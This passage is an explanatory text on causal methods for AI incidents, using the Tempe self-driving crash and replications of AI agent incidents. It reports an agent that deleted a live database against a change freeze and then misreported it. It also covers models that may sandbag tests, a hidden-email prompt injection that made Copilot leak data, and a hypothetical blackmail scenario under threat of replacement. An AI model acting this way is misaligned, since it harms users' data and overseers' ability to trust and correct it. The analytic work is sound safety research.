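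Dul (2020), in *Comparing NCA and QCA*, shows the same disagreement in a study by Emmenegger of job security rules in Western Europe. Using fuzzy-set QCA, Emmenegger tested six conditions and found none necessary for strong job security. With the same data, NCA found three:

| Condition | Effect size | p-value | Membership needed for job security above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong labour movement | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
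| Religious denomination | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Strong religious parties | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.20 |

The third result, for religious parties, is borderline. A common correction for testing six conditions divides the 0.05 threshold by six, giving 0.0083, and the p-value is slightly above that.

QCA would code a country that scores 0.29 for its labour movement as lacking a strong one. By that coding, the claim that job security requires a strong labour movement is false, but job security may still require at least a weak one. In a case like this, someone trying to prevent a harm by removing a condition would have to remove nearly all of it.

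Calibration can also create disagreements. Many researchers calibrate with a logistic curve, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. With anchors at 0, 5 and 10, attack D's scores of 3 and 7 become roughly 0.23 and 0.77, which moves it closer to the upper-left corner. Dul warns that this can fill a corner that was empty in the original data. He prefers a conversion that preserves the cases' relative positions, unless there is a substantive reason to use the curve.

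NCA usually finds more necessary conditions than fuzzy-set QCA, but the reverse can happen. Suppose every attack involved a model with a capability of 9 or 10, and the worst harm, at level 9, involved a model that scored 9. Every case would lie on or below the diagonal, so fuzzy-set QCA would give a consistency of 1.00. But NCA would find no empty corner within the observed range, because the worst harm involved a model with the lowest observed score. These data could not show whether a model that scored 5 would have been enough.

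### Outliers and missing severe cases

A few cases determine the ceiling, so one unusual case can change it a lot. Suppose the researcher finds an eleventh attack, K, with a capability of 1 and a harm of 9. The effect size with a step-shaped ceiling falls from 0.23 to 0.11, and the capability needed for level 7 falls from 3 to 1.

NCA permits some exceptions, and Vis and Dul cite an earlier suggestion that up to 5% of cases can be counterexamples. That may be acceptable in a study of sales staff. In a safety test, however, the researcher is looking for counterexamples like attack K, which disproves the developer's claim if its scores are correct. Nobody should drop it merely because it lies far from the other attacks.

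The top of the ceiling is especially uncertain because severe cases are usually rare. In the example, the requirement of 6 for harm at level 10 depends entirely on attack G. Only four of the original ten attacks reached level 7 or above, and all four involved a capability of at least 3. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, up to 53% of attacks that reach level 7 or above could still involve a capability below 3.

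The corner may also be empty only because most attackers use strong models, just as a yes-or-no condition can look necessary only because it is common.

### When the capability score is too low

A model's score depends on the tools testers give it and the effort they put in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had critical capabilities. OpenAI then ran more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the model met the critical threshold "with the right tools and access". Google tries to test models with suitable tools and computing power, but acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities.

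A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

An understated capability score moves a case to the left on the plot, towards the empty corner, making the harm appear to need less capability than it does. Perhaps the model in attack K scored 1 because the testers gave it no tools, and it scores 5 with the tools that the attackers used. If so, the case lies exactly on the developer's line and no longer refutes the claim. But the researcher has to retest the other models with those tools too. If the tools add 2 points to each model on the original line, that line moves to y = 2 + x, and K is an exception again.

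The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a developer works out the threshold from models tested with tools, then tests a new model without them. The new model scores 4, which would limit the harm to level 8, but with tools it would score 6, which is enough for level 10.

### Skilled attackers and weak models

The model capability an attack needs also depends on the attacker. An expert can cause severe harm while using a model that contributes almost nothing, and such a case would fill the upper-left corner. Google's levels for misuse avoid this problem by counting only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. A researcher testing the claim on real incidents would have to judge how much of the harm in each was due to the model.

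Researchers also need to plot different groups of attackers separately. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It has another for models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. On a shared plot, the well-funded teams' cases could hide a requirement that applies to novices.

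### Use on AI harm

Dul counts hundreds of published articles that use NCA and names fields including marketing, supply chains, public health and clinical psychology. AI harm is not among them. Public incident reports would be poor material for a first study because they seldom give the model's version, let alone a capability score. The severe harms in the developers' policies are also rare or have never happened, so the upper part of the plot would be almost empty however much capability those harms require.

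Experiments are a more promising source of data, and Dul notes that NCA can use them. Researchers could give volunteers of similar skill models of different strengths, ask them to attempt a harmless task that resembles part of an attack, and plot how far each volunteer gets. This would produce many cases with weak models, including some in which volunteers try hard with little help. If nobody with a weak model got past a certain step, that would be evidence that the step needs a stronger model, at least for people with that level of skill and those tools.

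## Asking whether one incident would have happened without a condition

Courts often must decide what caused a single injury, with no other cases to compare it with. They usually apply the but-for test, asking whether the outcome would have occurred if one condition had been absent and the rest unchanged. In the version Robertson (2009) describes, the court imagines that altered scenario and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. The court can only judge what is probable, because nobody can observe the scenario.

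An investigator can apply the test to an AI incident from a desk:

1. Fix the outcome. "The car hit her" and "she died" may need different answers.
2. Build a timeline, using logs and video before anyone's memory.
3. List the conditions, including safeguards that were missing or switched off.
4. Remove one condition in thought. Hold everything else fixed, except what depends on that condition.
5. State what would have taken its place.
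6. Write down the answer and the evidence for it. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

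The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
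| 5.6 | 44.3 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.6–44.8 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label becomes "bicycle", with a predicted path outside the car's lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The label becomes "bicycle" again, now in the car's path. The software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
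| 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator begins to steer |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

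### Removing one condition at a time

To find out what the emergency braking would have done, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, the police calculated that she needed to get only 2.1 feet further, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace. The fourth step lets later events change because an investigator who held the moment of impact fixed would overlook the extra time that braking gave her.

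The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Its results also look slightly better than the system's specifications allow. The system was meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have begun. The system could reduce the car's speed by at most 30 mph for a cyclist and 28 mph for a pedestrian, so the car would still have been going more than 13 mph.

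Separate evidence comes from a track test in which Thatcham Research, a British firm, drove a standard car of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

The answer also depends on what Uber would have done instead of disabling the braking. If the company had simply left the braking on, the two radars might have interfered with each other. The simulation represents a car whose engineers had already solved that problem, as Uber and Volvo did after the crash.

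The NTSB asked what an attentive operator could have done. The car was still in a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. Even so, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond, which would probably have been enough. It is less certain that taking away the phone would have prevented the crash. As the NTSB notes, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so an operator without a phone might still have been inattentive.

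Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several features of the software, so this result cannot show which change mattered.

Without the one-second delay in braking, the car would probably still have hit her. The software would have gone straight to its next rule, which allowed hard braking only if this could still prevent the collision. By then, braking within the software's limit of 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) could no longer prevent it, so the software would have sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently.

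If Uber had removed both rules, Herzberg might have survived even if the car had still hit her. The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left when the software registered the emergency. If braking at 0.71 g had begun at once, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph, if at all, instead of 39 mph. With the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up still in place, the car would have taken more than a second to reach full braking and would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

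The investigator can record the answers like this:

| Condition removed | Replacement | Would the car still have hit her? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator looking at her phone | Operator watching the road | Probably not | Sight lines and braking tests |
| Volvo braking switched off | Volvo braking on, without interference | Probably not | Volvo's simulation and the track test |
| Uber's software as it was | Software from September 2018 | No, according to Uber | Uber's simulation |
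| One-second delay | Alarm and gentle slowing | Probably | The software's design |
| Only one operator | A second employee logging events on a laptop | Unknown | Judgement |
| Managers rarely checking the cameras | Regular checks | Unknown | Judgement |
| Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk | Herzberg using the crosswalk 380 feet away | No | Her position |

The "unknown" answers do not mean that Uber was blameless. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. The second person's job was to note unusual events, but that person might also have seen Herzberg or discouraged the operator from watching television. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, although it seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and nobody knows what a review would have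 revealed.

Some conditions pass the but-for test but aren't worth changing. If the car had set off one second later, Herzberg would probably have been out of its way. But making every test car leave a second later would not reduce crashes on average, because it would endanger another pedestrian as often as it saved one. Investigators therefore also need to ask whether a condition makes such crashes more likely over many trips.

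### From one crash to crashes in general

If the Tempe crash would not have happened with Volvo's braking on, this shows at most that the missing braking was necessary for that crash (an INUS condition, in Mackie's terms). It does not support the broader claim that self-driving test cars hit pedestrians only when the developer has switched off a backup braking system. A test car going too fast for its backup system could hit somebody with that system on.

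A passed but-for test therefore cannot establish a general claim of necessity, but one well-documented harm without the condition can refute it.

For example, someone might claim that Uber's test cars crash only when their operators are not paying attention. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving these cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the test car. In a different case, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. This operator was clearly paying attention, so the claim is false.

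Whether a case counts against a claim depends on how the claim defines the outcome and the population. Macrae recounts that a few days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla steered by its Autopilot system drifted out of its lane and hit a barrier, killing the driver. This crash refutes the claim that automated driving kills only when the software fails to recognise a pedestrian. But Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the crash would not count against a claim limited beforehand to cars meant to drive themselves.

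These cases are consistent with other claims but give them little support. The NTSB also blamed driver inattention for two crashes involving partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. With Tempe, that makes three crashes, all involving an inattentive human. Even if these three were a random sample, exceptions could still make up as much as 63% of such crashes by the exact form of the 3/n rule.

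### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose an AI agent reads two malicious emails, and each is enough to make it send the same file to the same thief. The theft would still have happened with only one of the emails. Neither email therefore counts as a cause under the test, even though nothing else prompted the theft.

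A backup cause creates a similar problem. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

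The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a repair called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to Mackie and to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) judged that no criticism of Wright's theory had undermined its central idea.

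In the email theft, one sufficient set contains the first email, the agent's access to the file, its outgoing channel and its tendency to follow injected instructions. Without the first email, the rest of this set is not sufficient. The set doesn't need the second email, so the first email is a cause even though the second was also present. The same reasoning makes the second email a cause too.

The NESS test also counts Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the bottle breaking, because the bottle was no longer standing when Billy's rock arrived. Strevens applied the same reasoning to the sultan's mother.

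Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed another repair, which uses a small model of the incident. Each event is a variable, and an equation states what it depends on:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit
bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

In the 2015 version of the definition, a condition is an actual cause of an outcome if three things are true:

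- The condition and the outcome both occurred.
- We can freeze some other facts as they actually were, possibly none, so that changing the condition makes the outcome disappear.
- The condition contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause.

To test Suzy's throw, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we remove her throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause. With the two emails, we have to remove both to prevent the theft, so the definition treats the pair as the cause and each email as part of it.

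The braking delay in Tempe worked like Suzy's throw. It kept the car from braking hard for one second. If only the delay had been removed, the rule against braking that could not prevent a collision would have taken over and little would have changed, so the delay fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that the other rule was not yet acting and then remove the delay, the car brakes hard. The delay was therefore an actual cause of the car's failure to brake hard during that second. An engineer who trusted the but-for test might have left the delay in place as harmless. Uber removed both rules after the crash.

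Halpern proves that any condition that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Investigators can therefore treat a condition that passes as a cause, if they are right about what would have happened without it. If a condition fails the test, they should look for a second sufficient cause or a backup. The NESS test usually gives the same answer as the Halpern-Pearl definition. According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), a definition based on the NESS test is equivalent to an earlier Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that the standard examples satisfy.

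The Halpern-Pearl definition has its own weaknesses. Halpern and Pearl revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015, partly because other researchers kept finding counterexamples. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes who threw but not whose rock hit, nothing in it distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's.

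Software can take over some of the work once the investigator has supplied a model. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every actual cause in a given model, and shows that the method is practical for up to 15 variables.

### Fault trees and Why-Because Analysis

A fault tree helps investigators keep several paths in view. It starts from a harm and works down through "and" and "or" to basic events. A simplified tree for a car like Uber's might be:

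collision = pedestrian in the car's path and software fails and operator fails and backup braking fails

software fails = wrong prediction or sensor fault
operator fails = not looking or view blocked
backup braking fails = switched off or car too fast for it

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the harm, but not if any one of them is missing. This tree has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal cut sets, and the Tempe crash was caused by one of them: a pedestrian in the car's path, a wrong prediction, an operator not looking and backup braking switched off.

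The disabled braking appears in only four of the eight sets, so in this tree it is not necessary for collisions in general. The only event in all eight is a pedestrian in the car's path. A tree contains only the failures that someone thought of, and one event can trigger several failures. If thick fog could blind the sensors, the operator and the backup system together, then fog and a pedestrian would be enough for a collision.

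Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed Why-Because Analysis in Germany in the 1990s to explain accidents. Investigators start from the accident and repeatedly ask why. They draw an arrow from one event to another if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. Then they check whether the events with arrows into each event were together enough to produce it.

If an investigator explained the Tempe collision by Herzberg's crossing and the operator's phone use, both would pass the but-for test, but they would not be enough to explain the collision because the car could have braked by itself. Under the second check, the investigator would therefore have to look for the software's wrong prediction and the disabled Volvo system. The analysis can still go wrong when there is a backup cause, because the arrows depend on the but-for test.

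### Incidents with AI agents

In August 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposed a framework for finding the causes of incidents like these. It groups possible causes into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
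- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing an injected instruction.
- Cognitive errors are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

An investigator can use these groups as a checklist for the third step of the but-for procedure. For example, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The malicious email was a contextual factor. The scaffolding's failure to block the instructions or the outgoing data was a system factor. The cognitive error was that the model either failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or distinguished them and still followed them.

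Without the email, this attack could not have happened. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether a better filter would have stopped it, because the details of the scaffolding are not public. Investigators need three kinds of record to answer such questions:

| Record | What it should contain | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their times | Had the agent read the malicious text before the harmful step? |
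| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, recent changes and, for serious incidents, access to the system | Would the previous version have done the same? |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, and the state of each tool before and after | Could the agent have done the harm without this permission? |

Investigators may also be able to use these records to re-run the incident, but developers may delete them quickly. When the framework appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some business customers. The model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

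Change logs are especially useful when several changes may have combined to cause an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination. To find out which changes were necessary, an investigator would need a record of each one and a way to undo it separately.

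### Hindsight and the nearest human error

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a mistake called hindsight bias. In a statement attached to the Tempe report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place. Some evidence from before the crash supports this. Operators routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it.

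Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without harm. The lack of harm helps to explain why nobody stopped the behaviour, but does not mean it was safe. To limit hindsight bias, investigators can record what people knew at each point in the timeline and look for similar trips that ended safely.

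Hindsight can also affect tests done after the event. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is more useful because it accounts for where an ordinary driver would have been looking.

Investigators can also stop too early, at the human error closest to the harm. The NTSB told the US Senate that most of the 36,560 deaths on US highways in 2018 could be directly linked to human error. Because human error is present in most fatal crashes, identifying it gives investigators little guidance on how to prevent the next one.

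In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. The but-for test can't rank conditions this way, because each one either passes or fails. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) points out that people sometimes use "cause" for anything that contributed, and sometimes only for the factors they consider most significant for their purpose.

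The NTSB looked beyond the probable cause, which alone might suggest that Uber needed a better operator, and found that Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Macrae adds that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and that operators could not halt testing if they had a safety concern. HFACS, a scheme widely used in aviation, encourages this wider search by classifying causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the organisation.

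Conditions further from the crash are harder to test. To imagine the crash without "a poor safety culture", we have to say what Uber would have done differently with a better one. For example, it might already have installed the camera system it added after the crash, which sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The chime would probably have sounded before Herzberg stepped into the road.

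## Re-running incidents with one condition removed

Incidents with AI agents are easier to repeat than car crashes, because an agent and most of its surroundings are software. Investigators can build a copy of the situation with made-up data, give an agent the same task and let it make the mistake again without hurting anyone. They can then remove one condition and run the test again, whereas nobody can repeat the Tempe crash with an attentive operator at the wheel. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about online discussions. A real thread unfolds only once, but researchers can simulate one with and without a moderator's intervention.

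Because language models are not deterministic, an agent may delete a database in one run and not in the next, even if nothing has changed. Investigators therefore need to run the incident many times with the condition and many times without it, and compare how often the harm occurs.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of a user's company, SaaStr. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and nobody had attacked the agent. The loss apparently happened because the agent did its development work on the same database that the live site used.

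Wang and colleagues, whose ROGUE-AI project also produced the catalogue of agent incidents, treat a report like this as a causal claim with five parts:

| Part | In the Replit case |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment | A code project under a freeze on changes |
| Hazard | The project's tests use the live database |
| Action | The agent runs the tests |
| Harm | Live records disappear |

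To test the claim that agents cause the harm more often with the hazard than without it, the project rebuilt the situation offline. The user asks the agent to fix a broken feature that searches for executives. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, and the documentation mentions that they share a database with the live site. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 live records.

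A matched control is a copy of an experimental situation with only the condition under test removed. In the control for the Replit case, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. The task, the freeze, and the agent's reason to run the tests stay the same.

After each session, ordinary code checks whether the live records are still there. The agent's own account doesn't count, since the original Replit agent misreported what it had done. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two rates:

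effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The experimenters decide which sessions contain the hazard, so the difference between sessions with and without it cannot come from an unmeasured cause such as a product's popularity, which could have explained the difference in the example of the forty agents. But the two versions of a session must otherwise be the same, which code checks by comparing their files, tools and prompts. In seven replications no control passed this check, so something other than the hazard may explain part of the difference in those replications.

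The rebuilt version also has to resemble the incident. If a builder adds a deadline that the original agent never faced, the deadline might cause the harm. Wang and colleagues found four replications whose instructions contained an extra sentence about scoring or a deadline. With the sentence, 27 of 59 incident sessions ended in harm. After they removed it, 27 of 57 did, so the sentence made little difference.

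In the Replit case, models deleted the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 repeated sessions. The team also tried two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. A shared database is therefore dangerous with some models but is not sufficient to cause the deletion.

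### Results for 108 replications

The project built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from four companies three times in each condition. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

Wang and colleagues call a replication "supported" if the difference is statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, corrected for the number of replications. They call it "suggestive" if at least one incident session caused harm but the difference is not significant.

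| Outcome in the main runs | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported | 32 |
| Suggestive | 23 |
| Not reproduced | 51 |
| No control to compare with | 2 |

Some of the suggestive results may be real effects, but there were too few runs to confirm them. With 15 sessions in each condition, harm in four incident sessions and no control sessions gives a p-value of 0.0498, which is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold even before the correction.

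The team then returned to the 51 replications that had produced no harm. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of them without any change to the replication. Another 16 produced it after the builders gave the agent more turns, restored a missing detail or removed something that wasn't in the original report. This brought the number of replications that produced harm to 96 of 108, or 89%.

In 89% of the replications, at least one model, sometimes an old one, caused the harm in at least one session, which was enough for the replication to count as reproduced. This figure does not measure the chance that a current model would repeat a given incident.

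The results also varied greatly between incidents. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2%. Even incidents with the same kind of cause often ended differently, so the result for one incident doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

### What a failed replication leaves open

If 15 sessions of a rebuilt incident produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%. This limit applies only to the rebuilt version, which may differ from the original in ways that matter. Of the 12 replications in which no model reproduced the harm, seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems. The reports described the harmful command but included little of the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so the builders had to guess what those contained.

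A failed replication can also mean that models have improved. The 23 replications that succeeded only with older or weaker models probably involve mistakes that current models no longer make, so they are no reason to doubt the original reports.

Two checks suggest that replications often fail because of how the incident was rebuilt. In one, the team ran an inexpensive model through the replications and told it to follow every instruction. It still failed to cause harm in 44 of the 51 replications that had not reproduced the incident, but in only 6 of the 55 that were supported or suggestive. If a model that follows every instruction can't cause the harm, the other models' caution is probably not what prevented it.

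For the other check, a second AI builder reconstructed 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 incident sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the harm repeated in one version and not the other, so one reconstruction is not enough to cast doubt on a report.

### Why a harmless control does not prove necessity

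Harm occurred in at most 1% of control sessions, but this rate is low by design. Wang and colleagues require that nothing an agent does in the control can cause the harm, and they check this with a script that behaves recklessly. The rule ensures that the task alone cannot account for harm in the incident sessions. It also means that a harmless control mostly confirms that the builders followed the rule, and is little evidence that the harm requires the hazard.

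The original Replit agent had credentials for the live database, so it might have deleted the live data with a direct command even if the tests had used a temporary database. Such a deletion would refute the claim that agents delete live data only when tests share the live database. A control that makes the deletion impossible cannot produce this counterexample.

A supported replication therefore shows that the hazard produces harm in one setting. In Mackie's terms, the shared database is an INUS condition, meaning that it is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together cause the deletion. The others in the set are the task, the agent's access and a model that runs the tests without checking where they write.

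To test whether the shared test database is necessary, an investigator would have to remove only that database and leave open other paths to deletion, such as the direct command. The agent would keep its credentials and receive a variety of tasks. One deletion would refute the claim. If 300 independent sessions passed without a deletion, the rate of deletion by other paths would probably be below 1%, at least for those tasks and models.

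Harm in a control session deserves a close look for the same reason. It occurred in six replications, mostly in two that involved shopping. Either the builders left something dangerous in the control, or the harm can occur without the hazard that the report named.

### Changing a single step

Removing a hazard shows that it matters, but not why the model took the harmful step. To find out, Wang and colleagues went back to 208 harmful sessions and cut each one off just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model generate the next step five times with nothing changed, and five times under each of several edits. One edit removed the task's request for the harmful step, and another added a warning about the hazard to the last thing the model had read. Because any extra text might change a model's behaviour, the team also tried a placebo, a neutral note of the same length as the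 warning.

An edit counted as removing the harm if it cut the harm rate by at least half, the 95% intervals for the two rates did not overlap, and the neutral note had no such effect. With five repeats on each side, the intervals stay apart only if harm falls from five out of five to zero, so the count misses edits that prevented the harm most of the time. Even if all five repeats are harmless, the true harm rate could be as high as 45%.

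| Result | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| At least one edit removed the harm | 118 |
| The model had seen the hazard, and no edit removed the harm | 42 |
| The model rarely repeated the step | 14 |
| None of these | 34 |

In 62 of the 118 sessions, at least two different edits each prevented the harm on their own. For example, a task might ask for the harmful step when nothing the model had read mentioned the danger. If removing the request prevents the harm, and adding a warning also prevents it, then both conditions pass the but-for test, as we would expect if the harm required both. Recording only one cause for such a session would hide the other way to prevent the harm.

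In 42 sessions, the model caused harm even though it had seen the hazard, so agents do not cause harm only when nothing warns them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of these sessions. The edited conditions may still have mattered, even though no single edit helped. Two conditions may each have been enough to cause the harm, like the two malicious emails that both prompt the same theft, in which case only an edit that removed both would prevent it.

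The team also added notes throughout whole sessions. A note that stated the hazard and its consequence cut harm by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 of 40 sessions. These tests used replications in which the model had already caused harm in at least two of three runs, so the rate might have dropped somewhat by chance alone. The neutral note served as a control for this, and the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions with it.

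### The probability of necessity

When a harm has occurred with a condition present, we can ask how likely it is that the condition was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity (PN).

We can't observe PN directly, because no session runs both with and without the condition. But the harm rates from an experiment set limits on it. If p₁ is the rate with the condition and p₀ the lower rate without it, then:

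(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Suppose harm occurs in 50 of 100 sessions with the condition and would occur in 30 of the 100 without it. Removing the condition must then prevent at least 20 of the 50 harms, so PN is at least 0.4. It could be higher if removing the condition also causes new harms. For example, if removal prevented all 50 harms and caused 30 others, the totals would still be 50 and 30, but PN would be 1. If removing the condition never causes harm, PN equals the lower limit of 0.4.

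These limits also require that the two groups don't differ systematically in anything else that affects the harm. A well-run experiment meets this requirement, but incident reports usually don't. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk. Doubling the risk puts the lower limit at exactly 0.5, so a larger increase means the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the injury.

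The corresponding probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the condition would cause harm in a case that was harmless without it. Goyal and colleagues give an invented example in which 30% of online discussions turn into severe harassment without an automatic reply to the first uncivil message, and 8% do so with it. If the reply never causes severe harassment, PN is 0.73 and PS is 0.24. The missing reply was probably necessary for most of the harassment that occurred without it, but most discussions that avoided harassment with the reply would also have avoided it without one.

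In ROGUE-AI, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions. The lower limit for PN is therefore

1 − (1/549) / (64/357) ≈ 0.99

The lower limit for PS, (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), is 0.18. By these figures, removing the hazard would have prevented almost all of the harm, although the hazard usually did no harm when present.

The 0.99 needs caution because it is based on rates pooled across many different replications, some with more control sessions than others. The only harmful control session came from a group of replications about persuasion, in which GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in the incident condition. Wherever the model did cause harm in that condition and there was a control to compare with, the control rate was zero and the estimated lower limit is 1.

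The other caveat is that the builders made harm in the controls as close to impossible as they could, which pushes PN towards 1 whatever the hazard is. A high PN means these harms would not have happened in these settings without the hazard. It does not measure necessity consistency, which here is the share of all database deletions that involve a shared test database. Goyal and colleagues recommend presenting every such figure as a result "in simulation", since it applies to the real world only as far as the simulation resembles it.

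### Varying two conditions together

Testing the conditions of a conjunctive claim one at a time can give the wrong answer. A factorial experiment tests every combination. Suppose someone claims that an AI agent blackmails people only if it faces replacement and also has a goal that conflicts with its employer's. These invented rates of blackmail show three possible patterns:

| | Threat and conflict | Threat only | Conflict only | Neither |
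|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Neither matters | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

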